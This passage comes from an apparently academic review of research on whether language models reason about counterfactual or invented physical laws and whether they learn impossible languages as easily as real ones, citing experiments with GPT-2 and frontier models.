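Other experiments test whether a model follows a stored fact or a false statement in the prompt. Ortu and colleagues introduced the method in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024). A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can continue with "Apple" or "Google".

They traced the outcome to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The heads that favoured the fact mostly suppressed the copied word and did little to strengthen the fact itself. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. In GPT-2, increasing two heads' attention to the false word fivefold raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%.

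In the replication, GPT-2 was mostly completing a repeated sentence when it answered "Google", so it is unlikely to have accepted the redefinition. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" should have encouraged the true answer, but it lowered the share of factual answers to 3%. Rewording the second sentence as a question, "What company developed iPhone?", raised that share to 50%, although the stipulation was the same.

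Some of the supposed recall of facts is also doubtful. More than half of the original prompts for GPT-2 were about cars or computers, and nearly all of those required naming the company that makes a product. Product names like "Honda Aviator" often begin with the company's name, so the answer is already in the prompt. Boosting the same two heads worked much less well on other subjects.

The account also fit a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, less well. Disabling the head that most favoured the false word, or boosting the two that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether the mechanism in Llama is spread over more heads or their method missed the important ones.

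These experiments show how a network trades off memory against its prompt, but they don't show that it can reason within a counterfactual, because it can give the counterfactual answer by copying one word from the prompt. Asking for a consequence, such as the city where the iPhone's developer has its headquarters, would be more informative. A model that applied the redefinition would answer Mountain View, which does not appear in the prompt.

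### What would have happened otherwise

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, removed memory from the problem by training small networks on numbers instead of text. Every prompt listed pairs of numbers related by

y = βx + u,

where the slope β is the rule for that prompt and u is a random disturbance that differs from pair to pair. The prompt then pointed to one pair and asked what y would have been if x had had another value, x′. The answer is

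y′ = y + β(x′ − x).

Suppose the slope is 2 and the chosen pair is (3, 7). The disturbance is then 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A network that ignored this pair's disturbance would answer 10.

A transformer of the GPT-2 design and three older kinds of network all learned the task, and with enough pairs in the prompt the transformer came close to the smallest possible error. Transformers with only attention layers also learned the task, but a version without attention did no better than guessing the average. This fits the task, which requires copying x and y from the chosen pair. Networks trained on a greater variety of rules made smaller errors, including on rules drawn from a different distribution.

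The slope changed from prompt to prompt, so the networks could not rely on one memorised law, and their answers depended on the rule in each prompt. But the hypothetical change was to x, and the rule stayed the same. This is closer to asking where an apple would have landed if it had fallen from a higher branch than to asking what it would do without gravity. Miller and colleagues also trained the networks only on such problems, so their results show that a transformer can learn this kind of reasoning, but not whether language models learn it from ordinary text.

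### Three invented worlds

Experiments on behaviour use far stronger models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) described three worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv rather than F = ma), so a block reaches full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as the pull ends. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, which would have appeared in the models' training data mostly as mistaken ideas. There, heavy things fall faster than light ones, and smoke rises because rising is natural to it. The third is Decay World, where pendulums, hot cups, spinning tops and orbiting marbles all run down by 1% per second, with no friction or other cause. A weight on a spring that starts with a 10 cm swing is down to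 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

The prompts did not include these laws. Each model received 10 to 12 observations, proposed rules to explain them, rewrote the rules in a usable form, predicted what would happen in new situations, and reviewed its own work. Each stage took place in a new session, with only the written answers from earlier stages carried over. The models also had to avoid words such as "acceleration" and "energy". Each model did five runs per world, and a run passed only if it met every requirement before the review.

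| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

The total scores understate how well the models handled the physics. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five runs in the F = mv world, but failed three of them because its list of rules was redundant or badly organised. The scoring also penalised any mention of a forbidden idea, even when a model mentioned it only to reject it. Claude lost marks for writing that it would not "silently import a standard-physics answer" and giving an example of the kind of answer it would avoid. A model that names the real law in order to set it aside seems to be keeping the two sets of laws apart.

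Other failures were genuine. In four of its five runs in the first world, Gemini interpreted observations as following F = ma, the actual law in our world, even though they contradicted it. In Aristotle's world, Claude once predicted that a feather in an airless chamber would fall straight down, although a vacuum is impossible in that system.

The numerical predictions are more informative. In the F = mv world, the models made 45, and none combined the right direction of change with a ratio taken from real physics. In Decay World they made 60, all with the right direction, but 23 had the wrong ratio. The most common mistake was to assume that some hidden energy decays by 1% per second and to calculate everything else from that. The energy of a weight on a spring is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy falls to 37%, the swing falls only to about 61%. For a swing that starts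 at 10 cm, the prediction would be 6.1 cm instead of 3.7 cm.

Zhang concludes that the models' qualitative understanding diverges from their quantitative understanding. The 23 errors fit this conclusion, since the models seem to have applied real physics even though they had noticed that the world worked differently. However, Decay World is not entirely coherent. Zhang defines it as a world where every directly measurable quantity loses 1% per second, but not all of them can. The height to which a pendulum rises is roughly proportional to the square of the width of its swing, so if the width shrinks by 1% per second, the height shrinks by about 2%. A solver therefore has to decide which quantities the rule governs directly. It is natural to assume that the rule governs one underlying quantity, although this conflicts with the observations here.

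The models were also bad at noticing their mistakes. In 22 of the 30 runs that contained a content error, the model's final review reported none.

### Finding a law by experiment

Zhang's models could not test their ideas. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) let models experiment in 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces, such as an attraction that periodically turns into a repulsion. The models were told in the prompt that the laws might differ from ours. In each round, a model chose where to place particles and how fast to launch them, then received slightly noisy records of their paths. At the end, it submitted an explanation in words and a program that predicted the motion, and it passed only if both were good.

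Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds in a single attempt and 50% within five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. Several older or smaller models passed none. Both leading models did better with experiments they chose than with random ones, so they were doing more than fitting curves to the data they were given. They consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension.

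The two halves of the test bear on Chomsky's distinction between prediction and explanation. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds while its predictions continued to get better. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers. Claude revised its ideas more, and its explanations kept improving up to the limit of 16 rounds. On average, the two ended with nearly the same explanation score, 0.61 and 0.59 out of 1, so they differ more in style than in ability.

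A model might find a new law by recalling an old one and changing it slightly. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the role of memory using 118 problems from current research in six sciences. For each problem, they took a published formula, changed part of its structure or added to it, and hid the result in a simulator that the model could query. They also tested whether 14 models could write the published formula from a list of its variables, before seeing any data.

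Remembering the published formula helped models find that formula but not the full hidden law. On problems where every model could recall the published formula, the models recovered at least that formula in 92% of cases, compared with 61% where none could. They recovered the full law in only 12% to 13% of cases on both kinds of problem. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens as it passes through a substance, all 14 models found the textbook formula, but none found what the researchers had added to it.

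The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-6 recovered the full law in 42% of the problems, and in 39% of those whose published formula no model could recall. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, never recovered it. The hidden laws were plausible variants that respected the constraints of their fields, so the problems test whether a model can depart from a remembered formula, not whether it can reason about something physically impossible.

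Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, tested models on impossible physics without warning them. Their system, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes, where it can push, throw and hold things and build instruments. They tell the model to explore freely and report what it learns. Fourteen scenes each have one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. A discovery counts only if the report states the law correctly and recorded experiments support every claim.

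Of 12 models, only GPT-6-Astra made any discoveries, in 16.7% of its runs. It stated the altered law correctly in 19.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5 did so in 16.7%, but none of Claude's reports passed the evidence check. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra that laws might be altered, asked it to look for the changes and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. Part of the difficulty was therefore deciding what to investigate. In one scene, a force drove a red ball north but paused for a while after any push. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again but continued its planned tests, whereas GPT-6-Astra dropped its plan and worked out the rule.

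Another of GPT-6-Astra's runs involved a small piece of counterfactual reasoning. A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each was switching between red and blue regardless of the other's colour. Neither is possible in the real world. GPT-6-Astra then collided two red balls, which would both stay red under swapping but both turn blue under switching. They stayed red, which ruled out switching. To choose that experiment, a system has to work out what would happen under each impossible law and find a case where the outcomes differ.

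Yang and colleagues selected this one example, and the same model left most laws undiscovered. The models also tended to report strange laws where there were none. In a control scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of reports for claiming a false anomaly or an unsupported explanation. Only an OpenAI model won the contest, and the judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, so the result calls for some caution.

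These low scores don't show that a model cannot reason from an altered law, because every test required the model to find the law first. A physicist who knows what would follow if heavy things fell slowly might still fail to notice that they were falling slowly. The failure of three earlier models to apply the inverse-square law to unlabelled orbits is ambiguous in the same way.

### When the prompt states the rules

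Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, separated the two abilities by telling models exactly which rules of modal logic to use. Modal logic is the formal study of possibility and necessity. In it, a statement is possible if it is true in at least one world accessible from this one, and necessary if it is true in every accessible world. What follows from a statement then depends on which worlds are accessible from which.

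Suppose an alarm is sounding in the current world. If access always works in both directions, every accessible world has access to a world where the alarm is sounding, because it has access back to the current one. If the only rule is that two steps can always be replaced by one, an accessible world might not have access to any world where the alarm is sounding, since there may be no way back. Other problems depended on whether objects can appear or disappear between worlds.

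Each of the 160 main problems came in two versions with the same premises and question but different stated rules and opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a problem only if it answered both versions correctly. A model that ignored the rule would score 0%, one that guessed randomly would average 25%, and one that learned to give one fixed answer for each rule, without using the rest of the problem, could reach 50%.

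| Model | Reasoning mode | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | off | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | off | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | off | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | on | 88.1% |

Without reasoning mode, the two DeepSeek models scored close to what a model would get by ignoring the rule. Claude's score of 65% is partly due to formatting problems, which made at least one of its answers unusable in more than a quarter of the pairs. When both answers were usable, it got 90% of the pairs right.

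On the same prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 4.4% to 88.1% when it could reason before answering. The low score therefore resulted from making the model answer without reasoning first, not from a lack of the ability. The model still made some mistakes when it reasoned, and some plausible-looking derivations relied on a property of access that was not given in the prompt.

The models' tendency to fall back on a familiar logic explains only some of their errors. When Andrieu and Sileo left the rule out of the prompt, the models' answers tended to fit one of the standard systems, but these preferences did not reliably predict the models' errors when the prompt included the rule.

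The jump also affects how to interpret the experiments on hidden states, most of which record those states as the model reads a sentence, before it has written anything. If DeepSeek needs many written steps to work out what a rule permits, a probe applied to the original question might not detect the answer. A negative result would then be weak evidence about what the model can do with the rule.

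### Proofs about what is possible

Mathematics offers another kind of evidence, because its open problems are often about what is possible under fixed rules. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. As Zhang notes, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that one of its internal models had constructed a counterexample, which nine outside mathematicians helped verify. The counterexample showed that something Erdős believed impossible can be done. This is good evidence that a model can use the distinction between possible and impossible, at least in mathematics, but it is hardly evidence of how the model encodes that distinction. The reasoning in a long proof is in its written steps, so a correct proof does not show whether the model's hidden states mark impossible arrangements of points in any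 general way, let alone in the same way they mark a drink chilled with fire.

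## Do models learn every pattern equally easily?

The experiments on hidden states and invented worlds examine trained models. The claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is about training, so researchers test it by training new networks on real and invented languages and comparing their progress.

Small language models learn English more easily than heavily scrambled English, but they often learn backwards English about as easily as English. Their difficulty with rules that depend on counting words varies between experiments. Models seem to learn text more easily when nearby words predict each other. It is unclear whether the grammatical structures that linguists consider essential to human language also make text easier for them to learn.

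### Why a learner needs preferences

Suppose a learner of English has seen only one statement and its matching question, "The dog will bark" and "Will the dog bark?" The learner could conclude that English forms questions by moving the third word to the front, or by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Both rules fit the pair, so the learner needs some preference to choose between them. For "The dog in the corner will bark", moving the third word gives "In the dog the corner will bark?", while moving the auxiliary gives "Will the dog in the corner bark?" Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, uses these sentences to explain why linguists reject rules that count words for English.

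The no-free-lunch theorems, associated with David Wolpert and William Macready, generalize this point. Suppose a learner has to answer "yes" or "no" in n new cases, and every combination of correct answers is equally likely. For any one case, the correct answer is "yes" in half of the combinations, so whatever the learner guesses, it will be right in n/2 cases on average. With two new cases, for example, a learner that answers "yes" twice gets both right under one of the four combinations, one right under two of them, and none right under the last, for an average of one. Since every way of guessing has the same average, a learner that beats chance on some patterns must do worse than chance on others.

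A system that learned every pattern with equal ease could therefore not learn English from examples. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, infer that experiments in which models struggle with some languages only confirm a theorem. But the theorem does not specify which patterns a learner will find hard. A network could be very bad at learning patterns nobody would call a language and still learn English and every impossible language that linguists have described equally well. The open question is which patterns a network learns more easily, and whether children learn the same ones more easily. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* makes the related point that different learners will learn different languages from the same input.

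### Making an impossible language

Researchers usually make an impossible language by applying a simple program to millions of ordinary sentences. The table shows the main methods applied to an invented example.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | she reads long books at night |
| Random shuffle: a new order for every sentence | night she at books reads long |
| Shuffle by length: one fixed order for all six-word sentences | books she night reads at long |
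| Local shuffle: one fixed order within each group of three | long she reads night books at |
| Every other word first, then the rest | she long at reads books night |
| Full reversal | night at books long reads she |
| Partial reversal, from a random point on | she reads night at books long |
| Word counting: the verb's ending comes four words late | she read long books at night s |

Most of these programs move tokens rather than whole words. The reversed texts also contain a special marker, which in a partial reversal shows where the backwards part begins. Researchers add the same marker to the ordinary text they use for comparison, so that the extra token does not favour either language.

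They then train one copy of a network on each language and regularly test it on new sentences. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token, in bits).

A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The words "all the" from the example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook had a total surprisal of 1.56 bits, or 0.78 per word, so their perplexity is about 1.7. Plotting perplexity against the amount of training gives a learning curve. If the curve for English stays below the curve for an altered version, English is easier for the network to predict.

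However, perplexity also depends on how predictable a language is. Most of the changes in the table are reversible, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the English sentence. Each altered sentence has the same probability as the original, and an ideal predictor would have the same total surprisal for both. If a network does worse on the altered version, it has not learned that version as well. A random shuffle, by contrast, adds uncertainty that no learner could remove. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling them can add as much as 21.8 bits to a sentence's surprisal. Poor results on randomly shuffled text are therefore hardly evidence of a preference for human languages.

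### The experiment behind the essay

When Chomsky and colleagues wrote that programs learn both kinds of language "with equal facility", they linked to a single experiment. For that experiment, reported in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained an LSTM on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

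They made three altered versions of this text. Each sentence began as normal English and changed at a random point, shown by a marker. In one version, the rest of the sentence ran backwards, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" could become "The man whose dog", a marker, and "apples likes barks". In another, a random word appeared 23 times before the sentence continued. In the third, a fixed random code replaced every word after the marker with another. The researchers then checked whether the network gave the correct form of a verb, singular or plural, a higher probability than the incorrect form when the marker separated the verb from the words before it.

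| Training text | Correct verb form |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 79.3% |
| Reversed after the marker | 79.3% |
| One word repeated 23 times | 73.2% |
| Words replaced by a code | 75.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. To choose the right verb in the repetition task, the network had to count to 23 while keeping track of whether the subject was singular, which no human grammar requires.

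This is good evidence that a network can learn some very strange rules, but weaker evidence that it learns them as easily as English. Mitchell and Bowers measured accuracy after 40 passes through the text, and a network that learned one version much more slowly could have caught up by then. The results also varied between training runs, with a standard error of 4.6 points for the repetition task, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of six points. Finally, the experiment tested only whether the network made verbs agree with their subjects, which may not reflect how well it had learned the rest of the language.

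### GPT-2 and scrambled English

Kallini and colleagues compared whole learning curves. They trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 124 million weights, from scratch on a collection of English texts called BabyLM and on altered versions of it. They trained five copies of the model on each version, including the original, to see how much the results varied by chance.

Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. Randomly shuffled English was the hardest to learn, followed by English shuffled by sentence length and then by the local shuffles, which were harder when the groups were larger. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages were much closer to their control in perplexity, and the languages with counting rules were closer still.

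The researchers therefore examined the counting rules separately. They replaced singular and plural verb endings with markers placed directly after the verb, four tokens later, or four words later. The marker's surprisal at its correct position was lowest when it came directly after the verb and highest when the network had to count words. GPT-2's surprisal at a missing marker was also highest when the marker should have directly followed the verb. So the networks learned the counting rules, but not as well as the more natural rule.

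Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when words that predict each other are close together, a property called information locality. This would explain most of the ranking. Shuffling a sentence according to its length separates "long" from "books", whereas reversing it leaves them side by side. This bias would also help a model learn human languages, but it isn't specific to language, since nearby notes in a melody and nearby pixels in a picture predict each other too.

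### Counting or distance?

Hunter objected that the counting experiment didn't separate the effect of counting from the effect of distance. The marker is next to the verb in the natural version and four words away in the unnatural version, so GPT-2 may have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting.

Linguists do not claim that human languages avoid distant relationships. In "The dog in the corner will bark", the question rule moves "will" past five other words. Their claim is that such rules depend on constituents, groups of words that function as a unit, such as "the dog in the corner", and never on a fixed number of words. To test it, Hunter proposed comparing the counting language with one where the marker comes after the object of the verb, however long the object is. Two invented sentences illustrate the difference:

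| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
| She paint it in the small s shed | She paint it s in the small shed |
| She paint every chair her brother s built | She paint every chair her brother built s |

In both languages, the marker can be far from the verb. If a network learned the version in the right-hand column more easily, the reason would be less likely to be a preference for short distances and more likely to be a preference for constituents. The comparison is imperfect because researchers would have to decide what counts as an object in phrases like "look up the number".

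The objection seems right, and it undermines the part of the experiment most relevant to linguists' disagreements. It does not affect the results for shuffled languages, but a language with a different arbitrary word order for every sentence length is so unlike any human language that a model's difficulty learning it is little evidence about grammar. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, list Hunter's comparison as a question for future research. They also suggest giving networks a more limited memory, which might strengthen the preference for locality. A similar restriction brought the orbit network closer to Newton's law.

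### Twelve languages, then nine

A preference for English over altered English might not extend to other languages. To test this, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (*Anything Goes?*, 2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same million or so sentences into 12 languages from four families. Each language had nine altered versions, mostly shuffles.

In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at every point the researchers checked. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than the real version, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.353). In some languages, especially French, Italian and Portuguese, the differences between the real version and the mildest alterations shrank or lost statistical significance later in training.

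Perplexity did not separate real languages from impossible ones in general. GPT-2 had higher perplexity on Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English with every group of three tokens reordered. When Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort all the languages into real and impossible from their learning curves, it reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The test is strict because languages differ in how much a single token conveys, even in translations of the same sentences. But the results show that high perplexity is not a sign of impossibility, since children in Turkey learn Turkish without any trouble.

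The same researchers also tried noun phrases with a word order found in no known language, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". GPT-2 predicted these texts at least as well as real English, with slightly lower perplexity on average. This is probably because the altered texts always used the same word order, while real English allows both "five beautiful days" and "a beautiful five days".

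On another test, the unattested orders did worse. The researchers gave each network pairs of sentences, one in the real order and one in the altered order, and computed

The measure is the share of pairs in which the network trained on the real language preferred the real order, minus the share in which the network trained on the altered language preferred the altered order.

The result was positive for both unattested orders in all four languages tested, so networks trained on these orders applied them less consistently. But in English and Chinese it was positive for every altered version, including one that followed the language's usual order more strictly. The measure may therefore partly reflect something other than how natural the word order is, such as mistakes by the program that identified the noun phrases in the altered texts.

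Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached the opposite conclusion about impossible languages. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each, then compared the average height of the learning curves for each real language and its altered versions. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons. Chance alone would give an average of 27 (p = 0.892), so there was no sign of a general preference for real languages.

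The total combines alterations with very different effects. Swapping neighbouring tokens made a language harder in eight of nine cases. Reversing whole sentences did so in only two of nine, as did exchanging the first and third tokens. The other three alterations together made the language harder in 16 of 27 cases. Exchanging the first and third tokens leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so a large effect would be surprising. Full reversal keeps constituents together. It disrupts the relation between a name and a later pronoun, but much of the resulting grammar is not obviously impossible. For example, reversing an English sentence usually puts the object before the verb, which is the normal order in Japanese.

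Counting wins also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a huge one. In many of the 54 comparisons, the two curves were so close that it matters little which was lower. Such results are better described as "no difference" than as "a preference for the impossible".

That does not remove the conflict, because Yang and colleagues found reversed text harder to learn in all 12 languages. The two groups used different texts, amounts of training and ways of dividing words into tokens. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could have changed their results, but they argue that an explanation of why certain languages don't exist should not depend on these choices. This is a fair argument against using learning curves to explain human languages. It gives less support to the claim that the patterns are equally easy to learn, since even in Ziv and colleagues' data one alteration was harder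 in nearly every language.

### Slower, but not worse

A network that learns a language slowly may still end up learning it perfectly. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) separated learning speed from final performance in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* by using artificial languages simple enough that they could calculate the best possible score.

Each sentence combined several independent strings of symbols. In the control languages, the strings were placed one after another, so "abc" and "xyz" became "abcxyz". In the test languages, the strings' symbols alternated, giving "axbycz". Both versions contain the same symbols and the same total information, but in the second, a symbol's immediate neighbour doesn't help predict it. With nine alternating strings, the nearest helpful symbol is nine places back.

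GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score on all the languages. But it took longer to learn the alternating ones, and the delay generally grew with the number of strings. DeBERTa, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, learned both versions equally easily. The preference for nearby information may therefore come from predicting text from left to right, which people also have to do when they listen.

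In these experiments, the networks could learn every language, but some were harder to learn than others. Altering the word order of real languages can produce a similar pattern. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2026) describes networks that learned unusual versions of English and Japanese more slowly but eventually did about as well on some measures. Bowers and Mitchell note the researchers' warning that errors in the altered texts could explain part or all of the delay.

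Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, went beyond perplexity and tested whether networks trained on altered English could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. This ability declined only gradually as the alterations moved related words further apart. The networks did much worse at writing, producing far fewer good sentences than networks trained on English, especially at greater lengths.

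Janarthan and colleagues suggest that impossible languages might be absent from the world because speakers could not pass them on. If each generation produced poor sentences, the next would have poor examples to learn from. Small differences in ease of learning could then have large effects over many generations. But this would explain something different from what Chomsky has in mind. As Hunter notes, linguists suppose that no child's normal development would ever produce a counting language, not that such languages arose and died out.

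### Do larger models lose the preference?

Nearly all these networks are tiny by current standards. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 14 billion weights. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered version of English than on its control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
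|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Shuffle by length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Every other token first | 30.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Word counting | 32.9% | 2.2% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

For full reversal, the difference was 1.1% in GPT-2, and Llama 3.2 was even 0.5% better on the backwards text.

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar. The table gives only limited support to the claim about size. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights has smaller gaps than the Llama 3.2 model with six times as many. Within the Qwen family, making the model 28 times larger reduces the gap for word counting only from 2.2% to 1.2%. The smallest Qwen model already shows most of the improvement over GPT-2.

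Prior training is a more likely explanation. The Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of text before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered English. They already knew English, so they only had to learn how the researchers had scrambled it. A child or an untrained network has to learn the words, the grammar and the scrambling rule all at once. Isolating the effect of size would require training large networks from scratch on only an impossible language.

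Still, the experiment fits Chomsky's prediction that better models would also get better at impossible systems. However, the gap for randomly shuffled text did not shrink in the same way, and in the Qwen family it grew from 33.6% to 39.3%. No learner can predict a random order, so knowing English better helps only to a limited extent there.

### People can learn impossible rules too

In the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, researchers have disputed what these results mean. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who had worked on the GPT-2 experiments with Kallini and colleagues, argued there that language models can teach linguists something about language, and other researchers responded.

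Bowers and Mitchell replied that models often learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They argued that the hard cases were either random or mixed many word orders, one for each sentence length, which any theory would predict to be difficult. In their view, a model that learns an impossible language refutes the idea that models learn as people do, but a model's failure to learn one proves nothing. *Large language models are not about natural language* adds that randomly shuffled words are not a language because they have no structure.

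Futrell and Mahowald (2026) replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that every altered language in the GPT-2 study was harder to learn than English, not just two of them. They also denied that a model has to fail on impossible languages to be informative. They think that networks learn through soft biases, which make some patterns easier to learn without excluding the others, and that human biases may also be softer than linguists have assumed.

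Both sides describe the GPT-2 results accurately. All the altered languages were harder to learn, but only the shuffled ones were much harder. The two sides disagree about what would count as learning like a person, which depends on what people can learn.

In a 2003 experiment cited by Futrell and Mahowald, Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese along with impossible rules they had invented. One impossible rule put the word for "not" after the third word of the sentence, and another formed questions by reversing the statement. According to Mitchell and Bowers, the learners mastered both kinds of rule but responded faster on the real ones. Futrell and Mahowald report that in the Italian part, the learners picked up the impossible rules about as accurately and as quickly as the real ones.

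An earlier experiment had a different result. In 1993, Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, who had an exceptional gift for languages, and to a group of other adults. As Mitchell and Bowers describe it, everyone learned the language's natural rules. The others, but not Christopher, eventually learned unnatural rules that still depended on sentence structure, such as reversing the subject and verb to express negation. Nobody mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word. So people can learn some counting rules in some experiments, but probably not reliably.

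Chomsky's supporters put more weight on how people learn such rules. In the experiment by Musso and colleagues, more activity in Broca's area, a left frontal brain region long associated with language, was correlated with better performance on the natural rules but worse performance on the unnatural ones. *Large language models are not about natural language* cites this experiment and a 2002 experiment with invented languages as evidence that the brain itself distinguishes possible from impossible languages. On this view, people use general intelligence to solve impossible rules as puzzles.

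The brain studies support the idea that adults handle the two kinds of rule differently, but they are weaker evidence that the difference is inborn. The participants in the 2003 experiment had spoken German all their lives, and a rule based on counting to three is unlike anything in German, so their brains may have responded to the rule's unfamiliarity rather than its impossibility. Adults may also be a poor guide to children. *A promise of LLMs* describes children's tendency to make irregular language more regular, which adult learners and language models often lack. Kallini and Potts point out that the decisive experiment, raising children with only an impossible language, would be deeply unethical.

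If people can learn impossible rules by another route, a model's success does not show that it learns differently from people. Researchers would have to find out whether the model also uses another route.

### What networks encode after learning

Kallini and colleagues found some evidence about this inside GPT-2 networks trained on the counting languages. They ran each network on two sentences that were identical except that one had a singular subject and the other a plural one. They then copied a hidden state from the plural sentence into the singular one and checked whether the network now predicted the plural marker. They repeated this at every layer and position to trace where the network stored the subject's number.

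The networks learned the rules at different speeds but ended up with similar mechanisms. In all of them, the information was at the subject until about layer 3 and then moved to the last token before the marker, whether the marker came directly after the verb or four words later. With the natural rule, this copying worked nearly 100% of the time after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than with the counting rules.

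Mitchell and Bowers found something similar in their older network, where the weights used for natural and unnatural sentences overlapped substantially. These results are better evidence for Chomsky's side than the learning curves are. If the interpretation of the brain studies is right, people treat a counting rule as a puzzle, whereas the networks processed it much like any other grammar rule. However, brain activity and hidden states are very different measurements, and a human brain might also track singular and plural in the same way under both rules.

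None of this settles what a network trained on ordinary text encodes about grammar. String probability is an unreliable guide, but the probes that detected grammatical errors even in implausible sentences suggest that hidden states represent grammar partly separately from sentence probability.

A network could therefore learn backwards English as easily as English and still, after training on English, encode that "a glass of water cold" is wrong. But a probe that detects this error shows only that the network encodes departures from English, not departures from human language in general. A network that encoded which languages are impossible would have to treat the same word order as acceptable in Spanish, and classify a word-counting rule as impossible even in a language it had never seen.
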